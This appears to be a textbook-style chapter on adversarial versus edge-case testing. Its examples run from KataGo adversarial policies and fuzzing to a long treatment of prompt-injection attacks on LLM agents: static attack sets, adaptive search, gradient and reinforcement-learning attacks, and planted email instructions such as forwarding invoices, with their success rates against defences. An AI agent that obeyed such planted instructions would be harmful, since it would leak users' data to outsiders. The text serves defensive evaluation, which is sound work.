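Go provides a stronger test than image classification because the best Go programs play far better than any human, while the image classifiers may simply not have been very good. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mostly by playing against itself, so every opponent in those games was trying to win.

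Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network on any position but not read its weights. Its training used about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans, yet it loses to human amateurs.

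The attacker wins by tricking KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture. Searching longer helped KataGo, but even when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

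The search by Wang and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. They also programmed several odd styles of play by hand, roughly as an edge-case tester would, but these missed the weakness. None worked well against a version of KataGo with one earlier weakness fixed, although one won almost half its games as white against the unfixed version.

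The attacker's access contributed a lot to its success. When Wang and colleagues set the same attacker, which amateurs can beat, against two other superhuman programs without further training, it still won 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. A Go expert on the team then learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used it against several programs. A test against typical opponents could reasonably have ignored such positions before the attack became known, but afterwards any opponent who had read about the trick might play for them against a KataGo bot on a public server.

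KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The existing attacker then won none of 50 games against one repaired version. But after further training against repaired versions, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, still using a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in more depth. The first, practice on ring positions, cut the original attacker's win rate to zero, but an attacker retrained with 8% of the computation spent on the defence won 92% of its games. For the second, they alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final version beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds but lost 90% of its games to a newly trained one. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame,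 and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The repairs did make attacks harder, but the win rates depend heavily on how many positions the defender examines per move. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one attacker beat the December 2023 KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and in 27% when it examined 65,536. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 positions per move and 4% at 4,096. A tester who reported only one search setting could make the same repair look useless or nearly complete, depending on the setting.

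Nearly all the new attacks were still rings that differed in size, location or the stones inside. People find these differences slight, and anyone who has learned to avoid one ring can avoid the others, but the programs' learning did not carry over in the same way. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

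The results cover only one game, Go, and the programs tested share a training method that may make them unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee worst-case robustness. They also show that a defender learns little about its robustness to new attacks by beating a known attacker.

### Language models and agents

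Unlike rotations, the messages that a language model could receive are too numerous to cover with a grid, but sampling and search still differ in the same way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a recent attempt to use search in training, as Engstrom and colleagues did with their ten random changes. An automated attacker learns to write prompt injections while the models it attacks learn to resist them. The trained models became steadily more robust to prompt injections held out from training. Models that faced attackers that were also learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

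Early in training, the attacker used simple tricks, such as text that claims to override the system prompt. Stronger and more complex ones, such as text that imitates the model's own reasoning, appeared only later. A tester who stopped the search early would have found only the simple tricks and could have assumed there were no others. The result therefore depends on how long the search runs, as it did for the grid.

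These findings are more encouraging than those from Go, but held-out attacks are an easier test than the one the Go programs failed, in which Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished defender. Until a language model has been tested this way, its score on held-out attacks is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can practise on it.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports a case where defence looked easier than attack. In the Gandalf puzzle, an attacker tries to extract a password that a program is guarding. Language models wrote attackers that together got past the first six levels, then wrote new defences. Within ten rounds, none of the attackers in the test could get the password. The researchers rejected any defence that stopped answering harmless questions. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of test, because a guard that refuses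 everything is secure but useless. But the attackers came from the earlier stage, and the Go repairs also did well against fixed attackers, so the result may not hold against new ones.

How much a repair achieves depends on how many attacks it stops. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a finite list of N possible attacks, of which k still work. A random sample hits a working attack with probability k/N, so the expected wait for the next discovery is N/k samples. If N = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, the defender waits about 1,000 samples for her first discovery. If each repair stops only the attack she found, the waits get longer as k falls. The last attack takes about a million samples to find, and finding all 1,000 takes about 7.5 million. If all 1,000 exploit the same mechanism and she can repair that mechanism, she needs only the first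 discovery.

A person would put all the rings in Go in one family, but fixing the program's handling of one ring did not fix its handling of the others. Inputs belong in the same family for testing only if the program treats them alike, and these families may not match the ones people see. The same could be true of instructions planted in emails. If a developer trains an agent to ignore "forward the last ten invoices", a tester still has to check whether it ignores "share recent billing records with our auditor".

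## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

A developer can test whether an agent ignores planted instructions by collecting several hundred of them, putting each into an email and counting how often the agent obeys. Every email is hostile, and the developer can define success precisely, but somebody wrote the instructions before the agent or its latest defence existed. This collection is a *static attack set*. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or revises her inputs based on the particular system and its defences.

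A static attack set resembles ImageNet-C in that every system gets the same inputs, chosen without looking at the system under test. The set records what worked on earlier systems. A real attacker whose email fails can change it and send it again, but the emails in the set don't change. The test therefore simulates an attacker who copies old attacks and gives up when they fail. Such attackers exist, and a fixed set is a fair test of whether a system can withstand them, but it is a poor test of whether the system can withstand more persistent attackers.

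An attack doesn't need hostile wording. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past prompt-injection filters were not obviously harmful and did not openly tell the agent to disregard its user. They read like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text much more often.

Researchers still measure most success rates for prompt injection with fixed attack sets, according to *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an adaptive attacker for agents. One common source is AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents handling a user's office files, travel, chat messages and bank account. Its designers intended it to be a framework to which others would add new attacks, rather than a fixed set. *AgentDojo* (2024) warns that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence against any one attack. But the attacks that came with the benchmark were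 static, and Nasr and colleagues note that defences quickly beat them.

### How a defence comes to fit the list

A filter that stored every message in a public attack set and blocked exact copies would stop every attack in that set, but anyone could get past it by changing a word. A developer who trains a filter on known attacks can end up with something similar without noticing.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested PromptGuard, a filter that scans the text an agent retrieves, using 420 cases and five fixed wordings of the attacker's request. The filter cut the attack success rate from about 25% to zero for two wordings and from 46% to 0.2% for a third. For the other two, the rate fell only from 27% to 20% and from 42% to 31%. A benchmark with only the first three wordings would have made the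 filter look almost perfect.

Training the agent's own model on a fixed list has the same weakness. He and colleagues used two methods to train a small open model to resist injections. After training on fixed attacks alone, the model still obeyed 26.0% of fixed attacks of unfamiliar kinds, and a search program got past it in 50.0% of cases. After training on a varied collection of attacks that another program had generated, those figures were 4.2% and 17.5%.

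The variety of attacks mattered. In an earlier trial, the researchers rewarded the attacking program only for success, and it kept reusing two templates that worked. The model they trained on those attacks became slightly worse at resisting one unfamiliar kind of attack, which succeeded 30.7% of the time instead of 25.7%.

The same problem had already arisen in research on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly found flaws in most published defences. The standard attacks had been tuned against older defences, so a new defence could beat them without being any harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues thought tests with non-adaptive attacks had "very limited utility". Two years earlier, Carlini and a colleague had tested some defences against an attacker who didn't know the defences existed, only to show that they failed even then. The two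 later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly, and asked others not to cite the work in support of such tests.

### Twelve defences and four ways to adapt

Nasr and colleagues argue that language model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. They attacked 12 defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted each attack to the defence's design.

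Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some filter its input or output. Others rely on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that the model should repeat unless an attacker has hijacked it.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. Four families of attack differ in who or what makes the proposals. *Gradient-based* attacks use the defended model's weights to calculate which words to change. In *reinforcement learning*, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever scores well. *Search-based* attacks keep a pool of promising texts and use a language model to vary them. In the fourth family, people read the agent's response and think of something else to try.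 Nasr and colleagues chose the family they thought most likely to work on each defence, and checked the successes by hand in case the scoring program had counted a failed attack as a success.

Two of the prompt-based defences show the change most clearly. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks, and above 95% against both defences with a search-based attack.

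Their detailed results qualify those headline figures. The table gives some of these results, for 80 AgentDojo cases with a search of up to 800 queries each. The last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to ignore injections, and PIGuard is a filter. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions in the two runs.

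| Model | Added defence | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
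| MetaSecAlign | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who added Spotlighting would have measured 0% before and after, and couldn't have told whether it helped. The search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases without Spotlighting and 47% with it, so the "above 95%" doesn't hold for this model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise the search's success rate here too.

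PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, but attacks often succeeded without that knowledge. On Llama 3.3, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases with no information about how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the program that writes the attacks a full description of MELON.

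The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool use after each submission, but were not told whether a defence was present. They beat every challenge. Both the participants and the search program attempted 29 scenarios; the participants as a group succeeded in all of them, and the program in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because the group counts as successful if any one of them succeeds, while the program had a single run at each scenario. Of the three participants who each attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

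Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks, with different attacks and definitions of success. The competition results are even harder to compare. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The two versions probably drew different people, or people with different amounts of practice, since Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack.

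### How large is the gap?

He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences, this rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on one model, and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. The three defences that had looked strongest against static attacks on the first model all did much worse against adaptive attacks. The highest success rate against PIGuard rose from 5.7% to 50.0%, against MELON from 6.0% to 30.0%, and against MetaSecAlign from 4.5% to 25.0%.

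However, the two columns report results on different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on all 420. Adaptive attacks take too many resources for that, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases, chosen because a simple static attack had already worked on the undefended model. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but some of the increase probably comes from the choice of cases. The best static attack got past PIGuard in 24 of the 420 cases. If 20 of those 24 were among the chosen 40, the static attack would also have had a 50% success rate there. An overlap that large would be surprising, but there is probably some. To find out how much of the gap is due to adaptation, the static attacks would have to be run on the same 40 cases.

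An earlier government test avoids this problem. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute), describes a test of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AISI wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

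Testing on held-out tasks matters as much for attacks as for defences. If the testers had measured their attacks on the tasks used to develop them, the 81% could have come from wording that happened to suit those tasks. The new attacks also worked without adjustment in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an outsider who knows the model but not the details of the user's work could have used them.

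CAISI also repeated each of five attacks 25 times. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been practically 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed almost every time. The attacks' tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each task separately, because an average gives the harmless email and the ransom equal weight.

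### An email assistant tested both ways

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a bookkeeper's email, answers questions about it and sends messages on request. An edge-case tester checks whether the assistant sends the right things to the right people when the mail is unusual. An adversarial tester checks whether an outsider can get the assistant to send them an invoice just by emailing the bookkeeper. Both testers use invented mailboxes, and the table gives a reasonable plan for each test.

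| | Edge-case plan | Adversarial plan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Customer complaints, limits in the specification and combinations of unusual conditions, all listed beforehand | Known attacks to begin with, then emails that people and a search program revise after watching this assistant respond |
| Success criterion | The assistant passes if it sends the right content to the right people and nothing else | The attacker succeeds if an invoice reaches an outside address that the bookkeeper did not approve |
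| Tester's access | An ordinary user's, plus a log of everything sent | She can only add emails to the mailbox, but she knows how the defences work and sees each step the assistant takes |
| Stopping rule | Every listed case has run | In each of 40 scenarios, the first confirmed success or the 200th email |
| Number of tries | 600 cases with five runs each, or 3,000 runs | Up to 8,000 emails, plus 25 repeats of each successful one |
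| Reported figure | Share of runs that fail, for each condition | Share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within 1, 10, 100 and 200 emails, with the hours spent |

An adversarial tester sees more than a real outsider would, and she has to say so in her report. She also has to keep the other obstacles an outsider would face. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest against a simulated email assistant, an attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email from the mailbox, the email got past the defences, and the assistant then called the right tool correctly. A tester who pastes her text straight into the prompt skips the retrieval step, so her success rate will overstate that of an attacker who can only send email.

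Suppose the edge-case plan produces 30 failures in 3,000 runs, 25 of them in threads with more than 300 replies, where the assistant loses track of who has left the conversation. The company also sends the assistant 500 published attack emails, and none works. Under the adversarial plan, attacks succeed in two scenarios with the first email, in seven within ten emails, in 16 within 100 and in 18 within 200. The same assistant then has failure rates of 1%, 0% and 45%. These rates do not contradict one another, because the 1% applies to the listed conditions, the 0% to attackers who reuse old emails, and the 45% to an attacker who can watch the assistant and try up to 200 times.

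The company would repair different things after each test. To handle long threads, it might have the assistant check the current recipient list before sending anything. To stop the attacks, it might require the bookkeeper's approval for every new address. The company would then need to run the other test on each repair as well. Asking for approval may annoy a bookkeeper who writes to new customers all day, and the edge-case plan would show how often the assistant now fails to finish ordinary work.

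He and colleagues report the drop in task completion alongside the attack success rates in their main results. PromptGuard reduced the average success of static attacks from 33.3% to 10.3% on one model, but the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 44.5% to 25.5%.

The edge-case results also help the adversarial tester. If the assistant loses track of recipients in long threads, an outsider could try to exploit this by making a thread long. The tester would find that weakness much sooner by reading the edge-case report than by trying different emails.

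The edge-case plan always ends after 3,000 runs, but the adversarial tester's figure depends on when she stops. In the example, going from 100 to 200 emails adds only two scenarios, so the search seems to be levelling off. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. But one of their attacks, on a defence called Data Sentinel, scored badly for a long time, then improved rapidly after finding a few texts that partly worked. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of a search to check that it does not find more. If the tester had succeeded in nine scenarios within 100 emails and 18 within 200, she should keep going.

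### Cost, skill and repetition

A fixed set takes few resources to run and gives nearly the same result to everyone who uses it. Adaptive tests take more resources and their results vary more between users, and people who prefer fixed sets have good evidence for their view. Limited resources led He and colleagues to drop more than 90% of their cases. When Carlini and two colleagues examined a group of image defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

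Results also depend on who attacks and how. Nasr and colleagues got past MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases, but He and colleagues, using a search built on the same public software, succeeded in only 25% of cases on one model and 20% on the other. He and colleagues allowed 200 queries per case instead of 800, but this probably explains little, since half of the successes in the earlier test took 37 queries or fewer. The size of the target models is a more likely reason. He and colleagues attacked models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while Nasr and colleagues attacked one with 70 billion. Small models may not be capable enough to complete an attacker's task even when they attempt it. With no defence, the search succeeded in 57.5% and 35% of cases on the small models and in 100% on the large one.

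Sometimes an adaptive attack hardly works. *RAISED* (2026) reports a test of a published adaptive attack against the defence it describes and against other defences. In most combinations of model and defence, the attacking program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The defence's developers did not take this as evidence that it resists adaptive attackers, and limited their claims to static ones.

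Fixed attack sets work well for *regression testing*, which means rerunning the same tests after a change to the assistant. If an old attack starts to work again, the change has probably broken something, and the developer can find this out overnight at little expense. Both versions get the same emails, so a difference between their results is easy to interpret, apart from the random variation in a language model's replies. Regression testing works equally well for edge cases.

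An adaptive test can supply the emails for a fixed attack set. The search for them may be hard to repeat, but anyone with the same version of the assistant can resend an email that worked and confirm the attack without trusting the tester's skill. The emails may also work in other settings. Attacks collected in the *LLMail-Inject* contest succeeded 37% of the time against a simple coding agent and 28% to 45% of the time on file-management tasks.

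CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and beat each model at least once. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A developer should therefore build a fixed set from attacks that beat the most robust models, and replace them as new models become resistant to them.

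Adaptive tests are easier to compare when they state the attacker's budget. *AutoPI* gives the success rate as a function of the number of attempts, so readers can choose the figure for the attacker they expect. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacking program against each combination of model and defence, using the same budget of about 19,200 trial attacks each time. Equal budgets are fair in one sense, but the researchers set this one by watching how long the attacker kept improving against undefended models, and a defended model may take longer. He and colleagues found that successful attacks needed a median of 19 rounds to get past their own defence, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign.

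Testers can also publish their code and report who took part, how many hours they spent and what they knew. Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of a defence to release the code and the exact model they tested, which would spare the next attacker most of the work of rebuilding the defence. Nasr and colleagues add that designers should make it easy for others to try attacks by hand.

Running the same attack on a system with no defence also helps, because it gives readers an idea of how strong the attacker is. He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which simple static attacks had already worked, yet with no defence in place, their best adaptive attack succeeded in only 23 of them. Trying the static attacks first would have added the other 17. Against their own defence, the same adaptive attack succeeded in three cases, which is a large reduction, but the attacker was not very strong.

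Contests make the result depend less on a single tester's skill, and the comparison between models is fairer when the same crowd attacks all of them. CAISI found that people discovered far more successful attacks against some of the 13 models than against others. Few companies can hold a contest after every change to a product. The email company could run its fixed attack set and its edge cases every night and pay for a new adaptive test before each major release or whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.

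## Borderline cases: must there be an attacker?

The email assistant has an obvious attacker, an outsider who wants an invoice. Many tests that people call adversarial have no attacker. Aircraft engineers search for mid-air collisions that no one wants to cause, and researchers call a set of ordinary photographs adversarial because image classifiers get them wrong. Researchers use "adversarial" in at least three ways, and whether such tests count as adversarial depends on which meaning is used.

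### Three definitions

Following earlier work by Goodfellow, Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This *intent definition* classifies an input by its origin, not its content, so one of two identical photographs can be adversarial and the other not.

Much of the research they reviewed instead used a *small-change definition*, in which an adversarial example is a slightly altered version of an input that the model had handled correctly. This usage goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a different label.

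Under a *search definition*, an input is adversarial if somebody found it by optimising against the system, choosing which inputs to keep partly by how the system responded to them. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the intent definition, but they also call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, which supports the search definition. The law holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target, and this can happen without malice.

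The small-change definition is the easiest to fault. It would exclude the program that beat KataGo, which did not start from somebody else's game, and an email with a planted instruction, which need not be an altered version of a real one. But it would include the light JPEG compression in Ford and colleagues' test, although nobody meant it to cause errors.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. It began in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was connected to his office computer from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise from the storm added stray characters to his commands, and more programs crashed than he expected. He and his students then generated random characters on purpose. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990),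 Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on every version of Unix they tested.

They presented this as a study of reliability, and nobody in it wanted the programs to fail. But one of the bugs they found with random input was the kind that attackers look for. It came from the same careless programming practice that had let the Internet worm break into machines in 1988.

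Later fuzzers such as AFL are *coverage-guided*. They change an input slightly, record which parts of the program run, and keep the change if it reaches code that no earlier input had reached. Suppose a program reads a file only if it starts with four particular bytes. Random bytes pass that check about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) tries. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one after another. This takes about 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in total, and rather more in practice because the fuzzer also changes other parts of the file.

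Security teams now use fuzzers like this routinely, and so do criminals. Under the search definition, the inputs are adversarial either way. Under the intent definition, a file is adversarial if a criminal finds it, but not if a developer who only wants fewer crashes finds the same file. The intent definition seems an odd way to classify fuzzers, since both people run the same software with the same settings, but it makes more sense for sorting the crashes afterwards. The developer wants to fix every crash, while the criminal discards most of them because a crash is rarely useful to her unless it lets her run her own code.

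### Searching for near-collisions

Random simulation isn't much help for aircraft because too few failures happen by chance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) instead used a search program to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The program chose the disturbances in each simulated encounter, such as how the pilots flew and responded. It searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

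This resembles an attack, except in what the search maximises. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t and p(xₜ) its probability in ordinary flying. Among all the sequences that end in a near-collision, the search looks for the one with the largest

Σ log p(xₜ)

This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the search looks for the most likely accident. An attacker has no reason to care how likely his own actions would have been in ordinary flying. A hostile pilot would therefore include in the sum only the disturbances he can't control.

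That can change the answer. Suppose one route to a collision requires both pilots to respond very slowly, each with a probability of one in 1,000. Another requires one pilot to make a bizarre series of turns, with a probability of one in 100 billion, while the other responds a little late, with a probability of one in ten. As accidents, the routes have probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion, so the stress test reports the slow responses. But a hostile pilot can do his part of either route at will, so only the other pilot's response is left to chance. He has a one in ten chance of success with the turns and a one in 1,000 chance with the slow responses, so he chooses the turns.

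A safety engineer trying to prevent accidents is right to ignore the turns, at least until she has dealt with the slow responses. To find out whether a hostile pilot could defeat the system, she has to run the search again with a different objective.

### Photographs and questions that models get wrong

ImageNet-A is a collection of 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded pictures from public websites, ran ResNet-50 on them and kept only those it mislabelled. Nobody altered the pictures, and the photographers were not trying to fool anything. A different network, DenseNet-121, also did poorly, labelling only about 2% of them correctly.

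The researchers kept only the difficult photographs that ResNet-50 mislabelled, so the 2% is not DenseNet-121's accuracy on difficult photographs in general. A classifier released years later was not used in the selection, so for that classifier ImageNet-A is a fixed set of hard pictures rather than the result of a search for its errors. Under the search definition, an input is therefore adversarial only in relation to a particular system.

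Adversarial NLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on people instead of a filter. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would give a different one. If the model got it right, the writer could try again. Other people checked that the target answer was correct. The researchers ran three rounds, using stronger models each time.

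In the intent definition, "attacker" has to mean somebody who would benefit from the failure outside the test, or a tester standing in for such a person. Read literally, the definition covers these statements, because people designed each one to cause a mistake. But the writers wanted their pay, the researchers wanted a harder benchmark and better training data, and nobody gained from the wrong answers themselves. If everyone who tries to make a system fail counts as an attacker, a tester who enters a five-character name in a registration form may be one too.

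### Contractors in place of bad luck

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired people to attack a system that had no real attackers. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The contractors wrote passages in which a character was injured but the classifier saw no problem. A software tool showed them which words influenced the classifier most and suggested replacements.

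The researchers then trained the classifier on the failures the contractors had found. After that, the time a contractor needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary continuations. The researchers had chosen violent stories as practice for future systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Like the aircraft engineers, they wanted to find failures too rare to turn up in a random sample.

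Search time is a measure from security, where a defender wants to make an attack take longer. It is harder to interpret when errors arise by chance, because a story generator can make them without anyone spending 26 minutes looking for them. Doubling the search time shows that the errors have become harder for these contractors to find, but not that the generator will produce them half as often.

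The table gives each definition's verdict on these cases.

| Case | Intent definition | Small-change definition | Search definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm noise in Miller's commands | No | Yes, if the command worked without it | No |
| Random fuzzing | No | No | No |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Only if the user is an attacker or stands in for one | Sometimes | Yes |
| Aircraft stress testing | No | No | Yes |
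| ImageNet-A | No | No | Yes, against ResNet-50 |
| Adversarial NLI | Only if read literally | No | Yes |
| Redwood's injury classifier | Only if read literally | Sometimes | Yes |

The intent definition depends on whether anyone is supposed to want the failure, and the search definition on whether the system's responses guided the choice of inputs, so the two often disagree. A tester needs to know both, because the first determines which failures count and the second determines what the failure rate means. It is clearer to use two terms. An *adversarial search* looks for failures by optimising against the system, whatever the search is for, while an *adversarial test* needs a stated attacker. The aircraft study is an adversarial search but not an adversarial test. A run of 500 old attack emails is an adversarial test, although nobody searched for weaknesses in the assistant that receives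 them.

### What companies call adversarial

Companies that test chatbots often use "adversarial" more broadly. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, covers both malicious input and input that is "inadvertently harmful". It distinguishes explicitly adversarial queries, which may be attempts to trick the model, from implicitly adversarial ones, which look innocent but touch on sensitive subjects such as health, finance or religion. A worried patient's question about a drug could therefore count as adversarial. The guide also tells developers to include uncommon uses and edge cases.

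Testers choose all these inputs in the same way. Google says standard test data should resemble what the model will encounter in use, whereas adversarial data should be likely to produce a bad output. The criterion for adversarial data is close to the search definition, except that the tester can rely on her own expectations without having seen how the model responds.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes each finding by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into the problem by accident. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) defines the adversary even more broadly, as one that need not be a physical person or have a malicious goal.

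There is a practical case for the broad usage. The same team can look for both kinds of failure, and dangerous medical advice is just as harmful to a user who asked in good faith. But if the team pools the results, the failure rate depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 8 of 400 innocent questions and 40 of 100 jailbreaks. The pooled failure rate is 48 in 500, or 9.6%. If the team used 250 of each next time, the rate would rise to 21% with no change to the chatbot. Microsoft's scheme avoids this problem as long as the team reports results separately for each kind of actor.

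### Should designers care who caused it?

Young and Leveson (2014), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, question whether designers should organise their work around attackers. Safety engineers try to prevent losses caused by well-meaning people, and security engineers try to prevent losses caused by hostile ones. Young and Leveson see the actor's intent as the key difference, but point out that investigators may never be able to establish it. The loss is the same whatever the intent. For example, the operators of a nuclear power station have to produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, whether the threat is a worn part or a saboteur.

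They also think that starting from a list of attackers is a poor way to design, because the designer has to guess who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. If she guesses wrong, she may put barriers in the wrong places, and barriers built against a sophisticated attacker do not always stop a crude one. WEP's designers, who expected attackers to search for the secret key, would be a good example.

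Young and Leveson propose starting with the losses that nobody can accept, then working out which actions by the system's controllers could lead to them. A controller can do something dangerous, fail to do something necessary, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late. The designer considers what could cause each of these errors, whether deliberate or accidental, only after identifying them. In Stuxnet, the sabotage of a set of centrifuges, the control system had a false reading of their speed and made them spin faster until they were damaged. A faulty sensor could have led to the same command. A designer who had made excessive speed impossible would have prevented the damage without knowing about either cause.

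This works well for the fallen stop sign, whether the wind or a vandal knocked it down. But the method was new to cybersecurity when Young and Leveson wrote, and they reported promising case studies rather than a completed comparison with other methods.

One reply is that intent changes how often dangerous states occur and in what combinations. Suppose a plant is in danger only if an alarm and a relief valve fail on the same day. Let A be a failure of the alarm and B a failure of the valve. Then

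P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a plant's alarm and valve each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. Now suppose an intruder gets into the control system on one day in 10,000. If he disables the alarm, he will almost certainly disable the valve too. The dangerous combination becomes about a hundred times as common, although neither device is less reliable than before. The intruder can also choose a day when the plant is running at full power.

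Young and Leveson want designers to prevent dangerous actions under worst-case conditions, not to add up probabilities. In a later paper, *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Leveson says that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. A designer who can rule out a dangerous state altogether doesn't need to estimate its probability. But many safeguards only make the state unlikely, and how well they do that depends on what causes it. A network designer following this method would list "receiver accepts an altered message" as a state to prevent, but she couldn't choose between CRC-32 and a keyed code without asking about attackers.

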